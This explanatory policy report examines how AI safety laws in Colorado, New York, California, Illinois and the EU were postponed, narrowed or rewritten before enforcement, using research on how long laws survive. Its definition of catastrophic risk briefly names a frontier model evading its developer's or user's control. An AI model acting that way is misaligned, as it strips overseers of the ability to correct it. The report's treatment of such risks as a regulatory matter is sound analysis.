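# Why AI safety laws get weakened between enactment and enforcement

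## What happens to a law between its passage and its first enforcement

AI safety laws place duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, to prevent some kind of harm. The European Union and several US states enacted such laws between 2024 and 2026, but most of the duties did not apply immediately. Legislatures usually set a start date months or years ahead so that agencies can write detailed rules and companies can prepare, and the first investigation may come later still. In the meantime, legislators, governors, regulators, courts and a higher level of government can all change the law's effect, and they have done so with several AI laws. Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act less than seven weeks before its start date. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) that the original act will never take effect.

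Enactment is when a bill becomes law, usually by signature or final vote. The effective date, called the date of application in the EU, is when the law's duties begin to bind those it covers. Enforcement means that the body in charge investigates or imposes penalties.

### Five laws with two different subjects

Colorado's act, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, which influence decisions on employment, housing, health care and similar matters, as the policy scholar Stefani Langehennig explained in *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation*. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to many of the same decisions, such as those on hiring, credit and public benefits, and also to AI built into regulated products.

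New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 concern catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The amended RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks.

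The EU AI Act also belongs partly in this group, because some of its rules cover general-purpose models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

| Law | Enacted | Original start date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
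| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Never took effect; its replacement, SB 26-189, binds from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | High-risk duties: 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | Partly in application; high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In effect since that date |
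| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 19 March 2026 | Rewritten in March 2026; binds from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 | Not yet in effect |

What happened to the laws on decisions about people may be a poor guide to what will happen to the frontier-risk laws. Colorado's replacement act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so banks, hospitals, landlords and employers all have a stake in its wording. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies currently meet the frontier thresholds, though the number could rise quickly by 2030. New York's legislature also found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the state's law requires less new work from them than Colorado's act required from a typical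 employer. The people the laws protect are in different positions too. People turned down for a job or a loan know it and can complain, whereas a catastrophic risk may have no identifiable victim until it is too late for the law to help.

### From the final vote to the first case

Changes a legislature makes to a bill before the final vote do not count as weakening a law, because there is no law yet. For example, CSIS records that California's legislators added a mandatory outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. After enactment, the legislature can still amend or repeal the law, but only by passing another bill, which can happen quickly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's page on *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the replacement act on 1 May 2026, the Senate took its final vote on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis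 signed it on 14 May. The act passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Amendments usually take longer in the EU, because the Commission has to propose them and both the Parliament and the Council have to agree.

Once a bill passes, the governor can sign or veto it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024. A governor can also sign a bill while asking for changes. Polis did this in 2024 with a statement warning of "a complex compliance regime", which left the text unchanged but put its revision on the agenda from the first day. New York has a more formal process called a chapter amendment. As KPMG describes it, the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature then takes up the changes as a separate bill. For RAISE, this took a little over three months. *New York Finalizes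 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, dates the first signature to 19 December 2025 and the second to 27 March 2026. Illinois had a single signature and no such bargain. Capitol News Illinois reported it on Monday 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July.

Publication is mostly clerical, and nobody can change the act's substance at this point. Officials give the act a chapter number or, in the EU, print it in the Official Journal, and the countdown to entry into force starts then.

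In rulemaking, an agency writes the detailed rules that a statute calls for, and much of what a company must do may depend on them. In Colorado, the office of Attorney General Phil Weiser must finish the rules by 1 January 2027, the same day the duties begin. The Colorado Attorney General's page on the rulemaking lists informal comments until 13 July 2026, draft rules on 11 August, a revised draft by 23 September and a comment deadline of 26 October at the earliest. The revised draft is dated 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), sent on the last day for comments, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected that several provisions went beyond the statute and asked for duties to start no earlier than twelve months after the final rules are published.

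An agency's rules can narrow a law or add to it. New York's amended act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, but it must withdraw that acceptance if the standard stops meeting that test. In the EU, standards bodies do part of the corresponding work by writing the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance with the high-risk rules. These bodies cannot amend the regulation, but if they are late, others can cite the delay as a reason to amend it.

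A legislature can move a law's effective date with a one-line amendment. Colorado's went from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 and then, with the replacement act, to 1 January 2027, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The EU moved its high-risk dates through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). New York's RAISE Act was originally due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment changing that date eight days after it had passed, so on paper the first version was briefly in effect. A legislature can also stagger the dates from the outset. Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety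 Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties for large developers begin in January 2028.

A legislature or an enforcer may give companies a grace period after a law takes effect. Colorado's legislature wrote one into the replacement act. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to cure a violation before suing, if a cure is possible. Weiser's office also gave a looser assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw complained that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and wanted the policy in the rules themselves. That is a fair legal point, but it also means that a promise of leniency does less lasting damage to a statute than a grace period in its text, because the next attorney general can drop the promise without a vote.

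Enforcement then requires an official to act, and a court can prevent that. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was suing to block Colorado's law with the US Justice Department on its side. The company, the department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, and the judge granted it. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Weiser may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, including SB 26-189. xAI has 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to file its request. If Weiser adopts them at the end of December, xAI could file as late as the end of January 2027, and the ruling would come at an unknown date after that. Companies will therefore have a duty to comply from 1 January, but for a time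 they will face no action from the attorney general if they don't. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* also says the order protects violations in that window from both penalties and investigation.

California is the only one of the three frontier-risk states where the duties are already in force. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and no enforcement action under it had become public by early December. Developers may be complying, or the state may not have looked hard for violations. Either way, the law's force in practice is not yet settled, and Ziosi and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) expect how California implements it to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

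### Five measures and seven forms of weakening

To compare a law before and after a change, it is enough to ask whom it covers, what they must do, when they must start, what the penalty is, and who enforces it. A law is weakened when a change after enactment makes at least one of those answers less demanding.

Postponing a law changes when its duties take effect but leaves them on the books. Narrowing its scope changes who must comply. New York's amendment did this by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Removing duties is often the most consequential change. Colorado's replacement act drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the centre of the 2024 act, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. Legislators can also lower penalties.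 In New York, as Morrison Foerster reports, a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million.

A legislature can also reduce the number of enforcers, for instance by taking away private individuals' right to sue. The American laws left little room for this because they already rely heavily on one official. In California, only the attorney general can bring an enforcement action, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). Illinois's law and Colorado's replacement act also rely on the attorney general alone. Having one enforcer makes it easier to weaken a law by agreeing not to enforce it, as in the Colorado court order. Such an agreement doesn't change the statute's text, so someone who reads only the statute will miss it.

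Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can change all five answers at once. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. The December 2025 executive order that CSIS describes set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt them.

### Weakening and repair

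Some changes after enactment are repairs, which make a law workable without reducing the protection it gives. A legislature might replace a term that nobody can apply, or create the office that is supposed to receive the reports the law requires. People who want a change will nearly always call it a repair, so the label doesn't show whether the law still protects people as well as it did. It is more useful to check each original duty and see whether the people it protected are worse off.

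New York's amendment contains both. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Clearer definitions answer that objection, but cutting the fine to a tenth of its size doesn't make a vague duty any clearer. The later start is harder to classify, because a new office needs time to set itself up. This report counts postponement as weakening even when there is a good reason for it, because the public still went without the law's protection for more than nine months. The amendment also made the act stronger in places. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists additions on incident response, ownership disclosure and regulatory oversight. Large developers must now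 file a statement of who owns them and pay towards the cost of administering the act, and the new office can fine those who fail to file $1,000 a day. These gains and losses can't be combined into a single score, but the office's power to demand more information could in time be worth more than the original, larger fine, if the office uses it.

Commentators disagree about Colorado's rewrite. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents it as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, stresses how many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt. The rewrite weakened the law on at least two of the five measures, because it removed the old act's main duty and set a start date eleven months later than first planned. However, the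 new act may well be easier to apply, and it gives people a right to human review of some adverse decisions.

Durability here means how far a law's original duties survive, because a law can lose them and still keep its place in the code. Colorado's replacement act occupies the same part of the state's consumer protection statute as the 2024 act it repealed. The Colorado Attorney General's website also uses the new act's name, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, for the 2024 law, which can hide the change.

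## What research on the survival of laws predicts

Colorado's legislature undid its first AI act within two years, but most policies last far longer. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected the histories of more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900, and estimated that just under 80% of those that narrowly passed are in place a century later. Political scientists who follow acts of Congress report that a new law stays at risk for about ten years. Both findings can be right, because a policy that is likely to last a century may still be in danger during its first two years, and most AI laws are no older than that.

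### A century of close referendums

A policy may have lasted fifty years because of the people who enacted it, or the public may have wanted it all along and would have got it eventually. To separate these explanations, Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. He kept only referendums whose result came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49.5%, so luck largely decides which becomes law. If the measures that narrowly passed still differ decades later from those that narrowly failed, passage itself must have caused the difference.

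After a hundred years, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in place, against just under 40% of the narrow losers. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short summary from Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, reports a gap of 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. The losers' share reaches almost 40% because their supporters try again, and many succeed within a few years or decades. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found the same pattern in local votes on land conservation, where municipalities that narrowly reject a referendum go on to hold about 0.5 more of them on average. Passage matters somewhat less for popular policies, since more of them would eventually pass anyway. When Freitas-Groff simulated measures with more than 55% support, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller.

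He attributes this to fading attention. An issue reaches the ballot when interest is unusually high, interest then drops back to normal, and nobody bothers to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters change their minds once they have lived with a policy, or that policies build their own support.

The exceptions fit this account. Policies that drew heavy news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected many people, persisted modestly less. A policy's fiscal impact made no difference. Persistence also seemed weaker where politicians could bargain over the amount of a policy as well as whether to have it at all, as with taxes and acts of Congress. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

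Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if it, or some version of it, was in operation. By that standard, New York's RAISE Act has survived even though its fines were cut tenfold, and Colorado's replacement act might count as a version of the law it repealed. The study is therefore good evidence that a law on a given subject will still exist in 2060 if it exists now, but much weaker evidence that the law will keep its original strength.

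### How often Congress changes its mind

A 2010 article by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell measured how often the federal domestic programmes that Congress set up between 1971 and 2003 were changed or ended. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarised the results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" and a 1% chance of being terminated. About 15% had ended within twenty years. Compounded over a decade, the 4 to 5% yearly chance means that between a third and two-fifths of programmes were altered or ended. Programmes that survived the decade intact were much more likely to continue unchanged.

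Jordan Ragusa, of the College of Charleston, took a standard list of landmark federal laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 and used a legal database to record every formal repeal of their provisions. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), he reported that the risk of repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, after enactment and then fell steadily. Divided party control lowered the risk by an estimated 25%, and it was 20% lower if the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber.

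The risk of repeal on this curve rises slowly rather than peaking right after a law is signed, probably because opponents have to win power before they can repeal anything. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that repeals spike when a united majority takes over after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did after the 1994 election. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, which describes the same research, reports that repeal becomes more likely as voters remove the coalition that enacted a law.

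Full repeal is rare. Birkhead and Ragusa's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* lists 89 major statutory repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Congress voted more than fifty times on repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which remains in force. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) examined that campaign alongside those against Prohibition and section 14(b) of the Taft–Hartley labour law. Only the campaign against Prohibition succeeded. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa told Republicans who had just regained control of Congress that they would find repeal surprisingly difficult.

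The studies disagree about whether a broad coalition protects a law. Patashnik reports that Ragusa and Birkhead found that a bill with the votes of the whole majority party is more likely to be repealed than one with the votes of half of each party. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Maltzman and Shipan modelled how long significant federal laws last before Congress amends them. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones, and argued that a unified coalition can entrench what it wants. Their later project report, which Grantome reproduces from the National Science Foundation's records, adds that laws passed under divided government are amended sooner.

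Part of the disagreement comes from what each pair of researchers counted. Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it, and a compromise leaves both sides with provisions they want to change, even if neither wants to lose the whole law. This doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because Ragusa's 2010 data counted the repeal of a single provision as a repeal, though it is also an amendment. Still, the safest reading is that votes from both parties protect a law better against abolition than against rewriting, which is what has happened to AI laws.

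### How a law comes to have defenders

Patashnik explains the dangerous first decade through policy feedback, the process by which a law changes the politics around it. People who receive benefits under a law will defend them, and companies will defend the law if it has led them to make investments that only pay off while it stands. A law can also break up the groups that opposed it.

His book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several federal reforms for years after they passed. Airline deregulation, enacted in 1978, lasted. Carriers rebuilt their route networks around it, new airlines entered the market, and the industry that had benefited from the old rules changed too much to lobby for their return. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but left in place the committees and lobbies that had produced them, and Congress soon added new ones.

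A law's survival also depends on when its benefits arrive. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that the Affordable Care Act struggled early on partly because some of its main benefits began three or four years after enactment, while people could see costs much sooner. He and the political scientist Kent Weaver regard it as a warning sign when a law spreads benefits thinly over many people and imposes large short-term losses on a particular group. Patashnik also said it is hard to build a coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of a disease, however much good they do overall.

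Feedback can also work against a law. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes studied clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. She calls the gap between what interest groups expect of a law when it passes and what it actually does the "fog of enactment". Electric utilities sometimes let a renewable-energy requirement pass because they expected little from it, then fought it once they understood what it would cost them. Ohio's legislature enacted such a requirement almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it back in 2019. A law may therefore pass easily only because its opponents have not yet worked out what it will cost them.

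Patashnik's account conflicts with that of Freitas-Groff, who looked for signs that policies create their own support and found none. If policies last because people stop thinking about them, as Freitas-Groff suggests, a law that has been in force for some years remains exposed if its subject stays in the news, however many people benefit from it. If Patashnik is right that policies last because of their defenders, such a law can be safe even while people keep arguing about it, as the Affordable Care Act has been. But Patashnik puts little weight on polls and thinks the mobilisation of interest groups matters most for whether a law lasts, so a policy could gain a determined lobby without changing the average voter's mind.

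### Four provisions undone early

The examples below are all federal, and in each, Congress removed a duty or a charge before it applied or within about a year of its start.

| Provision | Enacted | Original start | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act | July 1988 | In stages from January 1989 | Congress repealed it in late 1989 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404(b), for small companies | July 2002 | 2005 | Regulators postponed it repeatedly; Congress made the exemption permanent in July 2010 |
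| Affordable Care Act, 1099 reporting rule | March 2010 | January 2012 | Congress repealed it in April 2011 |
| Affordable Care Act, "Cadillac tax" | March 2010 | January 2018 | Congress postponed it to 2020, then to 2022, and repealed it in December 2019 |

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act limited what older Americans would have to pay for long hospital stays and added coverage for prescription drugs. Medicare beneficiaries paid for it, and those with higher incomes paid an extra premium from 1989, while the drug benefit was to come later. Many of the people who owed the most already had similar coverage from a former employer. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* presents the repeal as not meeting all of Ragusa's conditions for success. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress when the act was passed and when it was repealed, and Republicans held the presidency throughout,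 so no hostile majority had arrived in between.

The 1099 rule would have made businesses file a tax form for every vendor from which they bought more than $600 of goods in a year. It would have put paperwork on millions of firms and benefited only the Treasury. In August 2010, five months after enactment, Ragusa noted that some Democrats already favoured dropping it. In the same article, he estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision of the health law if Republicans won only the House. Republicans did win only the House, and Congress repealed the 1099 rule in April 2011. This was only a modest success for the forecast, because Ragusa attributed the high figure mainly to the law's size, which he guessed at 1,300 provisions.

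Economists who worked on the Affordable Care Act thought the Cadillac tax, a charge on expensive employer health plans, was one of the law's most important controls on spending. Employers and trade unions disliked it, and the public would have gained only indirectly, through slower growth in health costs. The tax was law for almost ten years, but nobody ever paid it.

Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires an outside auditor to attest to a company's internal financial controls. Large companies began to comply in 2004 and still do. For companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission kept postponing the deadline until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. The same requirement therefore survived only for the companies that had started to comply. The comparison is imperfect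 because small companies got their delays by arguing that an audit cost them more in proportion to their size, and that argument might have won them an exemption even without the delays. But each delay let them keep making that argument, and by 2010 no small company had an audited system in place that would have made the exemption less valuable to it.

These four cases show how a provision can be undone early, but not how often this happens. Some provisions survive a long delay. The Affordable Care Act's insurance subsidies and its expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, were also delayed by nearly four years, and both took effect in 2014. The people who would benefit were easy to identify, and hospitals and insurers expected to benefit too. Patashnik credits Medicaid with later helping to save the whole act. A long delay is dangerous mainly for a provision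 that has organised opponents and no organised supporters.

### Why a century of persistence says little about the first two years

The hundred-year survival rate for narrow winners in Freitas-Groff's data is just under 80%, but this doesn't show when the losses happened. The rate would be the same if they had all happened within two years of the vote. Spread evenly over the century, the losses would be 0.2 to 0.3% a year, well below the 1% a year at which federal programmes ended in their first decade. The two rates measure different things, however, and Freitas-Groff's measure also allows for policies that lapse and return in another version. Neither set of figures separates the period before a law took effect from the period after.

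Ragusa's rising curve also measures time from enactment rather than from the date a provision takes effect. Congress repealed the Cadillac tax in its tenth year, close to where his curve peaks, but the tax had not yet taken effect. When a legislature keeps postponing a duty, companies spend little on compliance and nobody receives a benefit that repeal would take away.

The claim that risk is highest before a law takes effect is therefore an inference from the feedback research and the cases, and nobody has measured it directly. The reasoning is that companies learn what a law will cost them while preparing for it, as they read draft rules and ask lawyers and suppliers for quotes, so Stokes's fog lifts for them before the start date. The people the law protects can see its benefits only once it is working, and may not notice them even then. So before the law takes effect, its opponents are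 well informed, while the people who would later defend it may not know that it concerns them.

In their project proposal, Maltzman and Shipan reasoned that firms will hold back from investing in compliance with a law they expect to be rescinded or revised. If so, the first postponement makes the next more likely, because firms that have spent nothing have no investment to protect and can truthfully tell legislators they are not ready.

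*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2018) sets out a formal model of when politicians abolish government agencies. In the model, politicians who are unsure of an agency's value wait to learn about it first, because abolition is hard to reverse. The risk of abolition therefore starts low and rises before it falls, contrary to the old rule that it simply falls with age. The same logic might protect a law that has yet to produce any results, so the model is a reason to expect few outright repeals before the start date. It gives much less reason to expect few postponements, because a legislature that postpones a law by a year loses very little it cannot get back, and can even describe the delay as time to learn.

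### What follows for AI laws

The research implies that an AI law is more likely to be weakened the longer the gap between its enactment and its effective date, and especially the more legislative sessions fall within that gap. The gap was 21 months for Colorado's 2024 act and more than two years for the EU's high-risk duties. For California's SB 53 it was three months, during which the legislature did not meet. On this reasoning alone, SB 53 should have been the safest of the five laws and the high-risk duties the most exposed, and so far they have been. New York's RAISE Act is an exception. It was rewritten despite a gap of only ninety days, because a short gap does not protect a law from a bargain that already exists.

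Postponements and narrower duties should be far more common than outright repeal, and they should not require a change of government. This prediction fits Colorado better than the repeal literature does. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in 2024 and again in 2026, so the change there did not come from a united majority returning to power, as Ragusa and Birkhead describe. The Medicare act of 1988 is a closer precedent, because it lost the support of the politicians who had passed it once the people paying for it objected.

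Patashnik and Weaver's warning sign separates the two groups of laws less clearly. Colorado's act fit it closely, because the costs fell on well-organised industries while the benefits were spread over everyone who might one day apply for a job or a loan. The frontier-risk laws burden far fewer companies, so they should meet less resistance at first. But their benefits are even more thinly spread, since nobody can show that a law saved them from a catastrophe that did not happen. These laws may therefore survive their first years because they have few opponents, but still lack supporters later, when heavier duties or a larger group of covered companies give somebody a reason to attack them. Auditors and safety staff whose jobs depend on the rules could become a small constituency for them.

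Fading attention protected most of the policies Freitas-Groff studied, but it is unlikely to protect AI laws for now. AI becomes more prominent in politics each year, which gives legislators new reasons to reopen any law on it. Change is therefore likely, but it could go in either direction. A serious incident could lead to demands for stricter rules as easily as a budget squeeze or a lobbying campaign could lead to demands for looser ones. AI laws are also highly negotiable, because their thresholds, fines, dates and definitions can all be changed by degrees. Freitas-Groff found that policies that can be adjusted in this way settle into weaker versions.

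The rate for federal programmes gives a rough idea of how unusual the past two years have been. The five AI laws had been in existence for a combined total of a little over five years, counting each from enactment to its first weakening, or to early December 2026 for California and Illinois. At 4 to 5% a year, the expected number of changes over that time is about 0.25, but three of the laws changed. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because programmes that hand out money have recipients from their first day, a postponement might not count as a mutation, and a state legislature can amend a law much faster than Congress can. These five laws are also on this list partly because they attracted attention. Even with generous allowance for all of that, the early risk looks several times higher than the ordinary one.

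Illinois will provide the clearest upcoming test, because its legislature will sit for a full session before the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. If the length of the delay before enforcement matters most, the audit duty is the part of the law most likely to be postponed or cut. If that duty reaches 2028 intact, the number and variety of organisations covered by the Colorado and EU laws would better explain what happened to them.

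## Signing a bill on condition that it is rewritten: New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature's leaders agreed on how to rewrite the RAISE Act before she signed it, so an early start date did not protect the act's central duty. They agreed to make the changes through a chapter amendment, a procedure that New York's governors use often.

### How a chapter amendment works

After a New York bill passes both houses, lawmakers by long custom hold it until the governor asks for it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. The state constitution gives her ten days to act once she receives it, not counting Sundays, or thirty days if the legislature is out of session, but it sets no deadline for sending it. A controversial bill that passes in June can therefore wait until December.

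If the governor objects to part of a bill, she can veto the bill or offer to sign it if the legislature promises to enact changes she proposes. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the bill's sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, a guide from the government reform group Reinvent Albany. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues an approval memo outlining the changes. The sponsors then introduce the changes as a second bill, called a chapter amendment, which usually passes between January and March. The original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill.

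The legislature has no legal obligation to pass the amendments it agreed to. Reinvent Albany describes the deal as a handshake, but knows of no chapter amendment that has been stopped or vetoed. When Democrats took the state Senate from Republicans in 2019, the new majority still passed six amendments to the previous year's bills.

These amendments were once mostly a way to fix technical errors. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) reported that she vetoed 140 of that year's 856 bills and vetoed or amended 228, which means she amended 88, or about one in eight of those she signed. A rewrite at signature is therefore a common risk for any New York bill with influential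 opponents, so the RAISE Act is weaker evidence than Colorado's law that AI laws are unusually likely to be weakened.

### Why the governor has the stronger hand

A governor who wants to amend a law already in force has to persuade legislators who supported it, and they can block the change by doing nothing. During a chapter-amendment negotiation, however, the bill is not yet law, and the governor can veto it if the talks fail. Its sponsors therefore have reason to accept almost any weaker version that is still better than no law.

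The legislature could, in principle, override a veto. When Bragg and Mellins wrote, Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three legislative sessions without overriding one. Richard Gottfried, who served in the Assembly for 52 years, told Bragg and Mellins that an override was "the nuclear option" and that governors have "bigger bombs" than legislators do. One source of the governor's leverage is the state budget, which the two sides negotiate soon after the December signings.

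The timing also helps the governor. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group suggested that legislators would have more leverage if they passed a bill in January or February and sent it to the governor immediately, because they could then override a veto in the same session. In late December, it is hard to draw attention to a dispute over wording. Because the bill still becomes law, its sponsors can announce a victory while few people read the amended version.

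Governors have reasons to compromise. A veto of a popular bill looks bad, and legislators sometimes hold out if they suspect a bluff, as they told City & State (*How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy*, 2021). Some amendments make a bill stricter, such as one agreed in 2021 that gave mortgage providers 30 days instead of 60 to send information to borrowers. Hochul has also complained that the legislature passes about 500 bills in just over a week, which leaves no time to discuss them beforehand.

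### From the June vote to the March signature

Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. The Senate's vote was nearly unanimous, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill reached Governor Hochul only in December.

In the second week of that month, Governor Hochul sent back a redline, a marked-up copy of the bill. It crossed out the entire text and replaced it with language from California's SB 53, with few changes. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* first reported the redline. AI companies had been urging her to follow California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

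Hochul initially treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, rejected it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what they recovered. Companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of California's 15 days, and would have to report incidents they reasonably believed had happened. A new state office would have broader authority than California had given any agency. Developers would have to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas the redline required them only to describe how they approach it. The sponsors did not get back the ban on releasing unsafe models or the coverage test based on computing costs.

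Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the condition from her approval memo: "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes another passage, in which she described the changes as "certain clarifications", although the agreement was to repeal the entire article the bill had created and replace it with a new one.

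The sponsors' side kept to the agreement. The amendment was before the legislature by 6 January 2026, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that it passed the Assembly on 11 March, went to the governor on 20 March and became law on 27 March. For the eight days before the amendment became law, New York nominally banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk.

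### What changed between the two texts

Both houses passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* amends it. The two versions differ in coverage, duties, start date, penalties and oversight, but neither requires an audit.

| Measure | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
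| Coverage | Developers that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, or a costly copy of one, and have spent over $100 million on such training in total | Some duties for anyone training a model with over 10^26 operations; heavier ones if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish and implement a safety protocol; prevent unreasonable risk; do not deploy a model that creates one | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
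| Audits | None required | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Start date | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general, with reports also going to the homeland security division | Attorney general, plus an office in the Department of Financial Services |

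The revenue test leaves some well-funded companies out of the heavier tier. A start-up can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training before it earns much, and City & State notes that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue. The final law also drops the provision on knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The original bill covered the smaller model if its computing cost more than $5 million. But the final law has no minimum cost, so it gives some duties to smaller developers that the bill would have missed. The clause on the attorney general's penalties, however, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a fine under that clause.

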